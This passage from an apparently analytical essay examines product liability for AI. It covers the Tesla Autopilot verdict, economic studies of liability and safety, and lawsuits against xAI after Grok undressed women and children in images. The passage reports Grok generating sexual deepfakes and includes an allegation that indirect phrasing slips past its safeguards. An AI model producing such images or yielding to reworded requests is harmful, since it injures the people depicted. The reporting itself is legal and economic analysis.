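A bill of $243 million would match the harm, as the jury valued it, if Tesla expected to pay for a little over half of such crashes. A bill of $170 million would match it if Tesla expected to pay for about three-quarters. Before this case Tesla had won the two Autopilot trials that reached juries in California and had settled other suits, so it probably expected to pay for a much smaller share than either of these. But the jury's figure of $59 million for one death is far more than the roughly $14 million that American transport officials use to value a life when they assess safety rules. McMichael and Viscusi would base awards for deaths on that kind of figure. If the total harm were nearer $20 million, $243 million would be right only if Tesla expected to pay for about one crash in twelve.

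The Chamber also argues that Florida courts typically refuse punitive damages when a product met industry standards, and that a state appeals court rejected them in 2025 in a case over another fatal Autopilot crash with similar facts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, likewise opposes any punitive award. If the Eleventh Circuit adopts the industry-standards argument, AI developers will benefit because their industry has few settled standards and they largely set their own.

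The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the net compensation Tesla owes, Electrek reported. The plaintiffs defend Bloom's ruling. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case lists the appeal as pending, and there seem to be no reports of a decision as of early December 2026.

### The settlement Tesla refused

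Before the trial, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Florida's offer-of-judgment law is much tougher than the federal Rule 68 because it applies to offers from either side and covers lawyers' fees. If a defendant rejects a formal offer and the judgment is at least 25% larger than the offer, the defendant owes the plaintiff's reasonable fees from the date of the offer.

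If the $60 million is treated as one offer, the threshold for recovering fees is $75 million. The current judgment is more than three times that, and the plaintiffs disclosed the offer when they asked for their fees. It is unclear whether the court has ordered Tesla to pay them. If the appeal eliminates the punitive damages, the judgment would fall to $42.6 million, less than the plaintiffs had offered to accept, and they would lose their claim to fees.

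Tesla had plausible reasons to refuse to settle for $60 million. It had never lost an Autopilot trial, and paying that amount would have set a price for every later claim. The verdict changed that calculation, and within weeks Tesla settled suits over two other 2019 crashes in California.

### What Tesla changed

In January 2026, five months after the verdict, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada. Cruise control remained standard, but drivers who wanted the car to steer itself had to pay for Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving. Pressure from a regulator is a more likely cause than the verdict, although the timing fits the verdict. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had brought a case over the names in 2022. In December 2025 it ruled that "Autopilot" was misleading and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state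 for 30 days. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had complied. Losing a month of sales in its largest American market would have hurt Tesla sooner than a judgment under appeal. Tesla also had a commercial reason to move drivers to a paid subscription.

Tesla had made other relevant changes before the jury heard the case. In 2021 it began using the camera inside the car to monitor drivers. In December 2023, after a federal investigation, it recalled about two million cars to strengthen their warnings. It does not appear to have adopted the remaining proposal that the plaintiffs stressed most, which was to prevent drivers from using its driver-assistance software on unsuitable roads.

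In a brief filed in July 2026, the Chamber argues that the verdict will push companies to drop safety features, since Tesla might have faced less liability if the car had offered no driver assistance. By then Tesla had already dropped Autopilot from its standard equipment, though the verdict may not have been the reason. Whether that made anyone less safe depends on whether automatic steering prevents crashes. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, reported little evidence that such systems do.

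## What product-liability history shows about safety and innovation

The Tesla verdict did not settle whether the threat of damages makes products safer, or whether it drives useful ones off the market. Economists have better evidence on both from small aircraft, hospitals and medical implants, because they could track accidents and inventions for years before and after the law changed.

American courts took about fifty years to build the product-liability law behind these suits. In the nineteenth century, a person injured by a product could generally sue only the direct seller, under a doctrine called privity of contract. Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer, so when a wheel collapsed, Buick argued that it owed him nothing. New York's highest court ruled against the company in 1916, but victims elsewhere waited decades for the same rule, and they still had to prove negligence.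 In 1963 California's supreme court dropped that requirement for defective products, in a case brought by William Greenman, who had been using a workshop tool when it threw a piece of wood at his forehead. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law courts often adopt, put strict liability for defective products in its 1965 Restatement, and most states accepted it. Courts later moved back toward negligence in design cases. Under the Institute's 1998 version, liability for a design depends on whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. For an AI image tool, that alternative would usually be a filter.

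### Pilots who could no longer sue

In the early 1980s the makers of small private aircraft faced hundreds of suits a year, some over planes built decades earlier. Annual sales fell from about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to 928 in 1994. That year Congress barred product-liability suits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old, which immediately covered about 65% of the fleet.

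Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) used the age limit as a natural experiment. A plane's design does not change when it turns 18, but after that date a pilot who crashes, or the pilot's family, cannot collect from the manufacturer. If accidents then fall, it is probably because pilots and owners are taking more care. Economists call the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss moral hazard.

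For the 2008 working paper, Helland and Tabarrok followed 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and controlled for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture. Losing the right to sue cut the yearly chance of an accident, normally about 0.74%, by roughly 11%. A separate test on planes that turned 18 after 1994 produced almost the same result. The effect disappeared when they ran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987. The published article reports a 13.6% reduction, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on Tabarrok's blog, Marginal Revolution. Owners also retired old planes sooner and flew them much less at night, although the night-flying figures cover only two years after the law.

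The study is convincing about pilots, but it cannot show whether liability made manufacturers build safer planes, because it holds the design fixed. Its lesson for AI depends on how much the victim can do to prevent the harm. A pilot decides when to fly and how often to have the engine inspected, while Molly Kelley could have done almost nothing to protect herself. Chatbot users fall somewhere in between, but probably few of them follow dangerous advice because they expect to win a lawsuit.

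Liability can also affect safety by raising prices. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that aircraft makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They blame those expenses for a 90% fall in sales and estimate that the accident rate rose by 25% to 35% because pilots were left flying older planes. Fuel prices and interest rates also hurt sales, so liability may have caused less of the fall than they claim. Nelson and Drews also found that expensive factory-built planes pushed some buyers toward home-built ones, which crash more often. Similarly, if lawsuits made commercial image tools expensive or tightly restricted, some users could switch to open-source models with no filter.

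### Deaths and injuries after tort reform

Since the 1980s many American states have passed "tort reforms", laws that limit injury suits or the damages they can bring. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, compared accidental deaths across states from 1981 to 2000, excluding deaths on the roads. They estimated that the reforms together were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper and easier to find, and that potential victims took more care.

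The table shows the main estimates alongside estimates that allow each state's death rate to follow its own trend, in case some states were already becoming safer for other reasons.

| Reform | Change in death rate | Change after allowing for state trends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | −3.5% | −2.2% |
| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% |
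| Limits on interest before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Subtracting the victim's insurance payments from the award | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Telling the jury about those insurance payments | +2.4% | −1.2% |

The product-liability effect disappears in the last column. The only estimate there that remains statistically significant by the usual standard links subtracting insurance payments to more deaths. Rubin and Shepherd call their results robust, but the 24,000 figure depends heavily on the simpler model. They also acknowledge that companies sell medicines in a national market, so comparing states cannot capture the whole effect of a state's law. Viscusi's comparison of states with and without punitive damages had the same problem.

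Public Citizen's *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005) called an early draft by Rubin and Shepherd "junk science", but Public Citizen is an advocacy group that campaigns for the right to sue. A more telling result is Rubin and Shepherd's own estimate, in *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006), that the tort reforms had led to about 7,500 more road deaths.

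Hospitals offer a cleaner test because a state's malpractice law applies to the doctors who work there. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared five states, including Texas and Florida, that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005 with 26 states that did not. Preventable injuries to patients rose gradually in the states with caps, by 10% to 15%, according to a review of the working paper on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new research. Deaths did not rise noticeably. The published version, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), reached the same conclusion about preventable injuries.

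The finding that weaker malpractice liability leads to more patient harm surprised its reviewer, Nora Freeman Engstrom. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and a careless doctor's insurance premium seldom rises after a claim. The injury data also come from hospital billing records, which are incomplete. Still, this is the best evidence for that link in the literature, and it suggests that a low claim rate does not always eliminate deterrence. Hospitals may explain why, since many pay their own claims and can change how everyone on a ward works.

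Some states also restricted joint and several liability, the rule that lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012) found in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* that accidental deaths fell afterwards. This fits the worry that makers of nudification apps would take less care if they expected a model's developer to pay the damages, though many already ignore the law.

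### When liability slows invention

In a 1993 article, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore examined large American manufacturers of the 1980s. They found that liability costs at average levels raised a company's research spending, relative to its size, by about 15%, but that very high costs reduced it. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) calls this kind of result plausible, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to invent safer products. Viscusi and Moore's evidence is weaker than the hospital study's because it compares companies at one point in time, and inventive companies may attract more suits.

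Liability can also discourage companies from supplying materials for useful products, as happened with medical implants. Vitek, a small company, made jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont because it had money. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits. Suppliers of these materials then stopped selling to makers of all kinds of implants, including heart valves, because the sales were too small to justify the risk.

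Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, a draft of an article published in 2022, compared patents for implants other than jaw and breast implants with patents for other medical devices. After 1990, the implant patents fell by 36% relative to the rest. The drop was larger for American companies than for foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Congress exempted material suppliers from most implant suits in 1998, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. DuPont's own patenting did not fall, because implants were a tiny part of its business.

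Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen again. A company such as OpenAI sells one general model to thousands of businesses, many of them start-ups that would go bankrupt after a large judgment. If victims could collect from the model's developer instead, it might refuse to serve the riskiest businesses, such as those making companion apps for lonely people or tools that interpret medical symptoms. That would be a loss if the products were useful, though refusing to serve nudification apps would be a gain. DuPont had little control over what Vitek built, but a developer that runs its own model can watch how customers use it and cut off only those who misuse it. It therefore has less reason to abandon a whole industry.

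Suits against the company that designed the product have had milder effects. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass product-liability case, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new device of the same type. Applications recovered soon after the case ended, and patenting did not slow. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were also safer than earlier ones. But an AI developer that held back a new chatbot for seven years would fall many generations behind, so it would probably redesign or settle much sooner.

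The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to from their headline numbers. Liability improved safety where the defendant controlled the risk, as in hospitals, and it spurred research when its cost was moderate. It seems to have done harm in aviation, where pilots controlled much of the risk and higher prices for new planes kept old ones flying. It also seems to have done harm among implant suppliers, which earned almost nothing from the sales that exposed them to lawsuits. A missing image filter looks most like the hospital case, because the developer can install one and the victim can do little to prevent the harm.

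### What managers told researchers

For RAND's *Designing Safer Products* (1983), George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed product-safety officials at large manufacturers about how lawsuits affect the people who design products, which statistics do not show. Their summary says that liability strongly influences design. But Schwartz (1994), in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, a review of the evidence, points out that the body of the study suggests liability had significantly improved safety at only one of the nine companies.

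Eads and Reuter also found that the signal was vague. Companies knew they had to be careful to avoid lawsuits, but engineers could not learn from verdicts what to change or how much care was enough. Juries in different states could reach opposite conclusions about the same design, often years after the company had replaced it.

Surveys produced more encouraging figures. Nathan Weber of the Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed the risk managers of large corporations in 1987. About 32% of the 232 companies covered had made a design safer because of product liability, and 37% had improved labels. The survey found few serious harms to business. Schwartz thinks dissatisfaction with this finding led to another survey in 1988, this time of 2,000 chief executives. Of the roughly 270 who replied, 35% had made products safer after actual claims, while 36% had dropped product lines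 and 30% had decided against introducing a new product. Executives with a grievance were probably more likely to reply, so these last figures may be too high.

Dropping a product can be good or bad. Merrell Dow withdrew Bendectin, an effective drug for nausea in pregnancy, after spending heavily to win almost every lawsuit claiming it caused birth defects. Contraceptives are harder to judge. Viscusi cites a 1990 National Academy of Sciences report finding that the United States had fallen a decade behind Europe in developing them, partly because of liability costs. But the same industry produced the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device whose maker, A.H. Robins, behaved deplorably in Schwartz's view and eventually paid victims $2.3 billion.

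Schwartz concludes that liability deters a moderate amount, well below what economic models predict. His most persuasive evidence comes from the safety director of a supermarket chain, who told him that managers often rejected a costly proposal when its only benefit was customer goodwill, but usually approved it if the director could show that it would have prevented a recent payout. Safety staff at an AI company may be able to use a lawsuit in the same way, by weighing the payout against the cost of delaying a release.

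### Asbestos, tobacco, the Pinto and vaccines

How much a lawsuit can prevent depends on when it arrives. The table compares four products.

| | Years from evidence of harm to effective liability | Who financed the suits | What victims received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 43 (1930 to 1973) | Lawyers on contingency fees | About 42% of what defendants and insurers spent |
| Tobacco | 48 (1950 to 1998) | Lawyers on contingency fees, whom states eventually hired | Nothing directly from the state settlements |
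| Ford Pinto | About 8 (1970 to 1978) | Lawyers on contingency fees | The award minus the lawyers' share |
| Childhood vaccines | 14 (1974 to 1988) | Lawyers on contingency fees, then a public fund | The full award, because the fund pays lawyers separately |

British government researchers showed in 1930 that asbestos dust was damaging textile workers' lungs. American workers could not sue effectively until 1973, when a federal appeals court upheld an award over the death of Clarence Borel, an insulation worker. Later in the 1970s, lawyers obtained letters from 1935 in which the president of one asbestos company told a rival's lawyer that the less said about asbestos, the better. These letters helped persuade juries to award punitive damages, but the executives who wrote them were long gone. When Borel's family won, American use of asbestos was about to fall and federal limits on workplace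 dust had just begun. The suits therefore mostly compensated people for harm caused by old decisions.

Stephen Carroll and colleagues at RAND (2005) estimated that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by 2002, at a cost of $70 billion to companies and insurers. Legal costs made up 58% of that, or about $1.38 for every dollar that reached a victim. More than 70 companies went bankrupt, which left many claimants with a fraction of what they were owed.

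Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but over the next four decades smokers and their families filed about 800 suits against cigarette makers without collecting anything. The companies told juries that smokers had chosen to smoke, and they spent so much on each case that the plaintiffs' lawyers ran out of money. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers. The companies' best defence, that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke, failed against a state, and private law firms working for a share of the recovery could now afford to fight. Minnesota's suit forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal files. In one memo from 1963, a tobacco company's lawyer wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

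In November 1998, 46 states settled with the major tobacco companies for about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies agreed to stop advertising on billboards and using cartoon characters, and they immediately raised prices by about 45 cents a pack. Higher prices reduce smoking, especially among teenagers, so the settlement probably saved lives even though smokers paid for it. States spent only a small part of the money on preventing smoking.

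The Pinto case moved much faster because the harm was sudden and easy to trace. Ford began selling the car in 1970. In 1972 one stalled on a California freeway, another car hit it from behind, and the fuel tank burst. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. Jurors learned that the tank had failed in Ford's own crash tests and that changes costing about $15 a car would have made it much safer. In February 1978 they awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

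Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars that June. But a magazine had exposed the problem in 1977, and federal regulators had found a defect in May, so the verdict was one pressure among several. A famous Ford memo that valued a life at about $200,000 is also often misunderstood. Gary Schwartz showed in a 1991 article that the memo concerned a proposed federal rule on rollovers for all American cars, and that the Pinto jury never saw it.

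Vaccine lawsuits are different because the manufacturers had often done nothing wrong. In 1974 British doctors described brain damage in children who had received the whooping-cough vaccine. Later research found little evidence that the vaccine caused it, but American lawsuits against its manufacturers rose to about 255 in 1986. The price of a dose went from well under a dollar to more than $11, and several manufacturers left the market.

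Congress responded with a no-fault fund, which opened in 1988 and is financed by a small tax on each dose. A family must apply to the fund before suing a manufacturer, but it does not have to prove negligence. An official table lists injuries that are presumed to be caused by a vaccine if they appear within a set time. The fund has paid more than $5 billion, and most of its spending reaches families. Claims bring out few company documents because families do not have to show what the manufacturer knew. The tax is no higher for a company with a worse safety record, so the fund gives manufacturers little reason to be careful. Even so, a vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one in the 1990s. Japan had used that type since 1981, and American regulators and researchers supported the change.

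### Guns and the 2005 shield

For firearms, Congress blocked most suits without creating a compensation fund. Starting in 1998, more than 30 cities and counties sued gun makers over the cost of shootings. In 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed to add locks and supervise its dealers in return for protection from some of these suits, and gun owners boycotted the company over the deal. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 then barred most claims against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products.

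The federal law that shields gun makers from lawsuits has exceptions. Families of children and teachers killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School argued that Remington had broken Connecticut's marketing rules, and its insurers paid them $73 million in 2022. But in 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously threw out Mexico's suit against American gun makers. Since federal product-safety regulators have no power over guns either, manufacturers have few outside reasons to design them differently. The law is based on the idea that only the criminal is to blame, and xAI makes a similar argument about people who use Grok to undress women in images. If Congress accepted that argument for AI, most deepfake suits against developers would end.

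### The uneasy case

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that suits over widely sold products often cost more than they are worth. Customers and regulators already punish a dangerous product. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after someone poisoned capsules in 1982, and Audi's American sales dropped by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own. The safety benefit of liability is only what it adds to this pressure, and Polinsky and Shavell say studies of several widely sold products found no measurable addition. Each dollar that reaches a victim costs more than a dollar in legal expenses, and many victims already have insurance.

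They accept that market pressure weakens when harm is rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace. They also think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen whose waters an oil spill ruins, because strangers cannot punish the company by shopping elsewhere. They do not ask courts or legislatures to change the law.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, law professors who study injury law, replied in the same journal that the case for product liability was easy to make. They argued that a few studies of a few products cannot show that liability adds nothing. Regulators and customers often learn about dangers from lawsuits, so the pressures that Polinsky and Shavell treat as separate from liability partly result from it. Goldberg and Zipursky also argued that letting injured people hold companies to account has value even when it changes nobody's behaviour.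 Hylton (2013) adds the economic objection that product suits mostly concern goods with obvious benefits and hidden risks, which markets handle badly.

Goldberg and Zipursky are right that the evidence is too thin for a general conclusion, and the asbestos and tobacco documents support their point about information. But Polinsky and Shavell are right to ask what liability adds, and in the Pinto case the answer is unclear.

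### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Deepfake victims fit the exception that Polinsky and Shavell make for strangers, because most have never been customers of the company whose model made the picture. Some customers choose a tool because it has no filter, so the market may reward the dangerous design. The harm is also hard to trace. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, the case for liability is strong here.

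The case for liability is weaker for chatbots, whose users are customers and whose failures make headlines. But conversations are private, so outsiders cannot easily see that one kind of answer keeps causing harm, and chatbots fit Hylton's description of products with obvious benefits and hidden risks. Regulation is also thinner than it is for the products Polinsky and Shavell had in mind. No American agency must approve a chatbot before its release, as the Food and Drug Administration must approve a drug, and none can order a recall, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can for cars.

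AI developers can also respond faster than Ford could. A company that runs its own model can change it for every user in a day, whereas Ford had to ask 1.5 million owners to visit a garage. But a lawsuit cannot change the design of an open-source model that people have already downloaded, just as it cannot change the design of an old Cessna. The evidence should come out sooner than it did for asbestos. In *Product Liability and Safety*, three defence lawyers, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), describe AI cases in which discovery produces design discussions and test data, and plaintiffs tell jurors that the company "chose speed to market over safety".

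The vaccine injury fund would be harder to copy for AI. It works because a child receives a recorded dose from a known manufacturer and officials can list the likely injuries. No such list exists for chatbots. Deepfakes cause a clear injury, but it is often unclear which developer's tool made them, and a fund that charged every developer the same amount would not reward those that installed filters.

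The vague signal that Eads and Reuter described may also persist for chatbots, where courts are still deciding whether the software is a product and engineers may not learn from a verdict which of many possible answers to change. The fix is clearer for image tools, since a developer facing a complaint over a fake nude knows to make the tool refuse requests to undress real people.

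## Lawsuits over sexual deepfakes

The lawsuits over Grok are the best evidence so far on whether suing gets a company to fix a product it knows how to fix. In December 2025 xAI opened Grok's image tool to everyone on the social network X, and users began telling it to undress women and children in photos. Victims have since sued xAI in California, New York, Arkansas and London. Few could sue under a statute written for such cases, because most American laws on fake nudes target the person who makes or posts the picture.

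### What the statutes offer

| Law | Whom a victim can sue | Fixed damages | Punitive damages | Who pays her lawyers if she wins | Does it reach the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal intimate-image statute, 2022 (15 U.S.C. 6851) | Anyone who discloses a real intimate picture without consent | $150,000 | Not mentioned | Defendant | No |
| Federal child-victim statute (18 U.S.C. 2255) | Anyone who commits one of the listed sex crimes against a minor | $150,000 | Yes | Defendant | Only if the developer itself committed the crime, which no court has decided |
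| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Nobody | None | None | Does not apply | No |
| DEFIANCE Act (not yet law) | Anyone who knowingly makes, shares or requests a sexual deepfake | $150,000 or $250,000 | Yes | Defendant, if the court agrees | Probably not |
| California's AB 621, 2025 | Makers, sharers, nudification services and those who knowingly help them | $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 for malice | Yes | Defendant | Only if it knowingly or recklessly helped |
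| Minnesota's nudification law, 2026 | Whoever owns or controls the tool | None, but up to three times the proven harm | Yes | Defendant | Yes, if it runs the tool |

Every law in this section that lets a victim sue uses one-way fee shifting. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice, as Senator Martin Heinrich's office explains. But it does not let victims sue for money.

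The DEFIANCE Act would create liability for individuals who make and spread sexual deepfakes but not for platforms, as Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* notes. It would have let Molly Kelley sue her friend, but probably not the company whose model he used. The Senate passed the bill without opposition on 13 January 2026, at the height of the outcry over Grok. The Senate had also passed a version in 2024, which stalled in the House. By early December the House had not voted on the new version, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks where members of Congress stand. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

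The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) goes further, treating anyone who runs a service whose primary purpose is making sexual deepfakes as having both created and disclosed the picture. So a woman in Kelley's position could sue the site even though her friend kept the images to himself. Grok has many other uses, so the rule wouldn't apply to it, and a victim would have to prove that xAI knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided the people who made and spread the picture.

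Narrow legal definitions can exclude some victims, whatever damages a law offers. The lead plaintiff in the first Grok class action found a picture of herself in a revealing bikini. California's law would probably not help her, because it requires visible genitals, anus or female nipples, or a depiction of sexual conduct. The federal definitions are similarly narrow. The Minnesota Legislature's *H.F.No. 1606* uses a broader definition from the state's criminal code, which includes the buttocks, breast and inner thigh. But it covers only claims that arose on or after 1 August 2026, and hers arose seven months earlier.

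The deepfake victim from the economic models, with $60,000 of harm, $100,000 in legal costs and a 60% chance of winning, would have a suit of different value under the two state laws. Both shift fees one way, so the suit is worth pJ − (1 − p)Cp. In California, the ordinary maximum of $50,000 gives 0.6 × $50,000 − 0.4 × $100,000, or −$10,000. If she proved malice and received $250,000, the value would rise to $110,000. In Minnesota, tripling her $60,000 would give an award of $180,000 and make the suit worth $68,000. To break even, she would need a 67% chance of winning on California's ordinary maximum, 36% on Minnesota's tripled damages and 29% on California's maximum for malice. In California, her lawyer would therefore look for messages in which managers rejected a filter, since the state treats despicable conduct as malicious if the defendant knew the probable harm and deliberately failed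 to avoid it.

### Ashley St. Clair and the Texas countersuit

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with xAI's owner, Elon Musk, sued the company on 15 January 2026. According to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?*, she alleges that Grok promised to stop making sexual images of her and then made many more, and that X stopped her account from earning money. She argues that xAI should be strictly liable because Grok is a defective product.

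xAI moved her case from state to federal court and sued her in Texas for breaching X's terms. Since November 2024 those terms have sent federal lawsuits to the Northern District of Texas, which Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) found surprising because X's headquarters are in a different district. The Northern District assigns cases according to the division where the plaintiff files, so the choice of courthouse influences the choice of judge. The judge in xAI's suit, Reed O'Connor, has owned Tesla stock, Fortune (2026) reported.

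In January a New York judge refused to issue an emergency order against xAI and asked why the case should not go to Texas. St. Clair later asked an appeals court to stop the transfer. In August xAI urged the Texas court to let its own suit continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. By then the two sides had spent seven months mostly disputing which court should hear the case.

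The countersuit claims that the victim broke a contract by suing, so she may end up owing the other side money, much as she might under the English rule. She could owe it even if a court later found that the images were unlawful. Most X users with some savings would consider that risk before suing.

### The January class action

A group of victims filed the first class action in federal court in California on 23 January. According to CyberScoop's *Undressed victims file class action lawsuit against xAI for Grok deepfakes*, their complaint relies on a *New York Times* count of 4.4 million images that Grok made in nine days, of which at least 1.8 million (41%) were sexualised. The complaint also cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million sexualised images, about 65% of roughly 4.6 million. The totals are similar, so the two estimates differ mainly on what counts as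 sexualised.

The complaint's general claims, such as negligence and product liability, don't require the images to show nudity, which is probably why the lawyers led with them. At California's minimum of $1,500 an image, 1.8 million images would come to $2.7 billion, but nobody has published how many would meet the statute's definition.

The lead plaintiff complained to X, which refused to take the picture down. According to Hendrix, it stayed up for three days and more than a hundred people saw it. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes the four plaintiffs in the case by July. One is a man who had posted a shirtless photograph. Another learned in February that police had arrested her father, who she alleges used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor. Those images never appeared on X. Differences like these could make it harder to certify a class.

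xAI fought the case on procedure before it reached the merits:

- In May it asked the court to make the plaintiffs use their real names. On 30 July Judge P. Casey Pitts refused, finding their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, reported.
- It asked him to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas. In late September he refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

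The ruling on names may be important because a woman who sues under her own name ties it permanently to pictures she wants people to forget, and no fee rule makes up for that harm. St. Clair's allegations of retaliation, and the fake video that users made of the British MP Jess Asato after she criticised Grok, suggest that the plaintiffs' fear was realistic. If courts had ordered victims to identify themselves, a smaller share would almost certainly have sued. The DEFIANCE Act would let judges protect plaintiffs with pseudonyms and sealed filings.

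### Suits for children

In mid-March three Tennessee teenagers filed a separate class action in California, and by July it had five child plaintiffs. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say that a man used an app built on xAI's technology to turn photographs of the girls into abuse images, then traded them for images of other children. Police arrested him. The plaintiffs accuse xAI of licensing Grok to such apps and processing the apps' requests on its own servers.

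These plaintiffs have two advantages over adult victims. Police told them what had happened, and a national database will alert them whenever the images appear in another criminal case, so they don't drop out at the first step, as most deepfake victims do. They can also claim $150,000 each without proving how much they lost. Lieff Cabraser says the class contains thousands of minors. If 4,000 of them qualified, xAI would owe $600 million.

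The child-victim statute applies only if the defendant committed one of the listed crimes, most of which require knowledge. xAI made more than 73,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2026, a figure that Riverfront Times says came out in the company's suit against one of its own users. The plaintiffs can cite these reports as evidence that xAI knew what its product was doing, though xAI can also use them to argue that it polices the product.

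Two Arkansas families sued in late July over images of daughters under 15. In August, a woman whose childhood abuse had circulated online for two decades filed another class action. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on real abuse images, including hers, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images*. She also alleges that Grok's safeguards mainly check the wording of a request, so indirect phrasing gets past them, and that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images it generates.

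The August suit could be the one in which xAI finds it hardest to blame users, because it concerns what the company itself put into the model. It resembles the claim over Anthropic's pirated books, in which the main question was whether a title was on a list. Investigators identify known abuse images by digital fingerprints, so if xAI kept its training data, an expert could check it for matches. Removing the images from a model already trained on them would be much more expensive than adding a filter.

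SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other lawsuits, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The reserve is good evidence that the company expects to pay something, but not that it has become more careful.

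### Section 230

All of these suits must contend with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else provided. If a man posts a fake nude on X, his victim can generally sue him but not X. The statute doesn't protect a company from suits over content that it created or developed itself, even in part.

So the question is who creates a Grok image. The user supplies a photograph and a short instruction, and the model produces the naked body. The federal appeals court that covers California asks whether a company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. A fake nude is unlawful because of the nudity, which comes entirely from the model. This reasoning favours the victims. xAI can answer that the court has also protected neutral tools, and that Grok, like photo-editing software, does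 what the user tells it. The comparison seems weak, because a person who edits a photograph by hand has to make the body herself.

In 2021 the same appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a driver's speed, after their sons died in a crash. The claim concerned the app's design, not anything a user had posted. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said they do not think it covers generative AI. In March 2026 a federal judge in Northern California, where the Grok class actions are pending, refused to dismiss a suit by investors who lost money to fraudulent advertisements on Meta's sites. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026), the investors' allegation that the scammers had used Meta's own generative AI tools was enough to defeat the company's Section 230 argument at that stage.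 Grok's role was larger, since it made the whole image and often posted it too.

Miller (2026) identified the teenagers' case as a possible test in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, but no ruling on Grok seems to have been reported as of early December 2026. The teenagers' lawyers also rely on federal trafficking law, which has had its own exception to Section 230 since 2018. That exception is narrow because courts have required the company itself to knowingly take part in the trafficking.

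A ruling that users create Grok's images would end these suits. It would also leave the California and Minnesota laws with little effect on xAI, because both yield to Section 230. If the victims win on this point, developers of other image tools will probably lose the Section 230 defence as well.

### Which came first, the suits or the safeguards

| Date in 2026 | Lawsuits, regulators and bans | What xAI did |
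|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Outcry from the press and politicians | Limited image tools on X to paying subscribers |
| 10 to 14 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok, and British and Californian officials open investigations | Said it had stopped Grok from undressing real people on X and would block such images where they are illegal |
| 15 to 26 January | St. Clair and the first class action sue, 35 state attorneys general write to xAI, and the EU opens proceedings | Sued St. Clair in Texas |
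| March | Teenagers sue, and an Amsterdam court orders xAI to stop | Insisted that its safeguards worked |
| 1 August | Minnesota's law takes effect | Disabled nudification for users in Minnesota |
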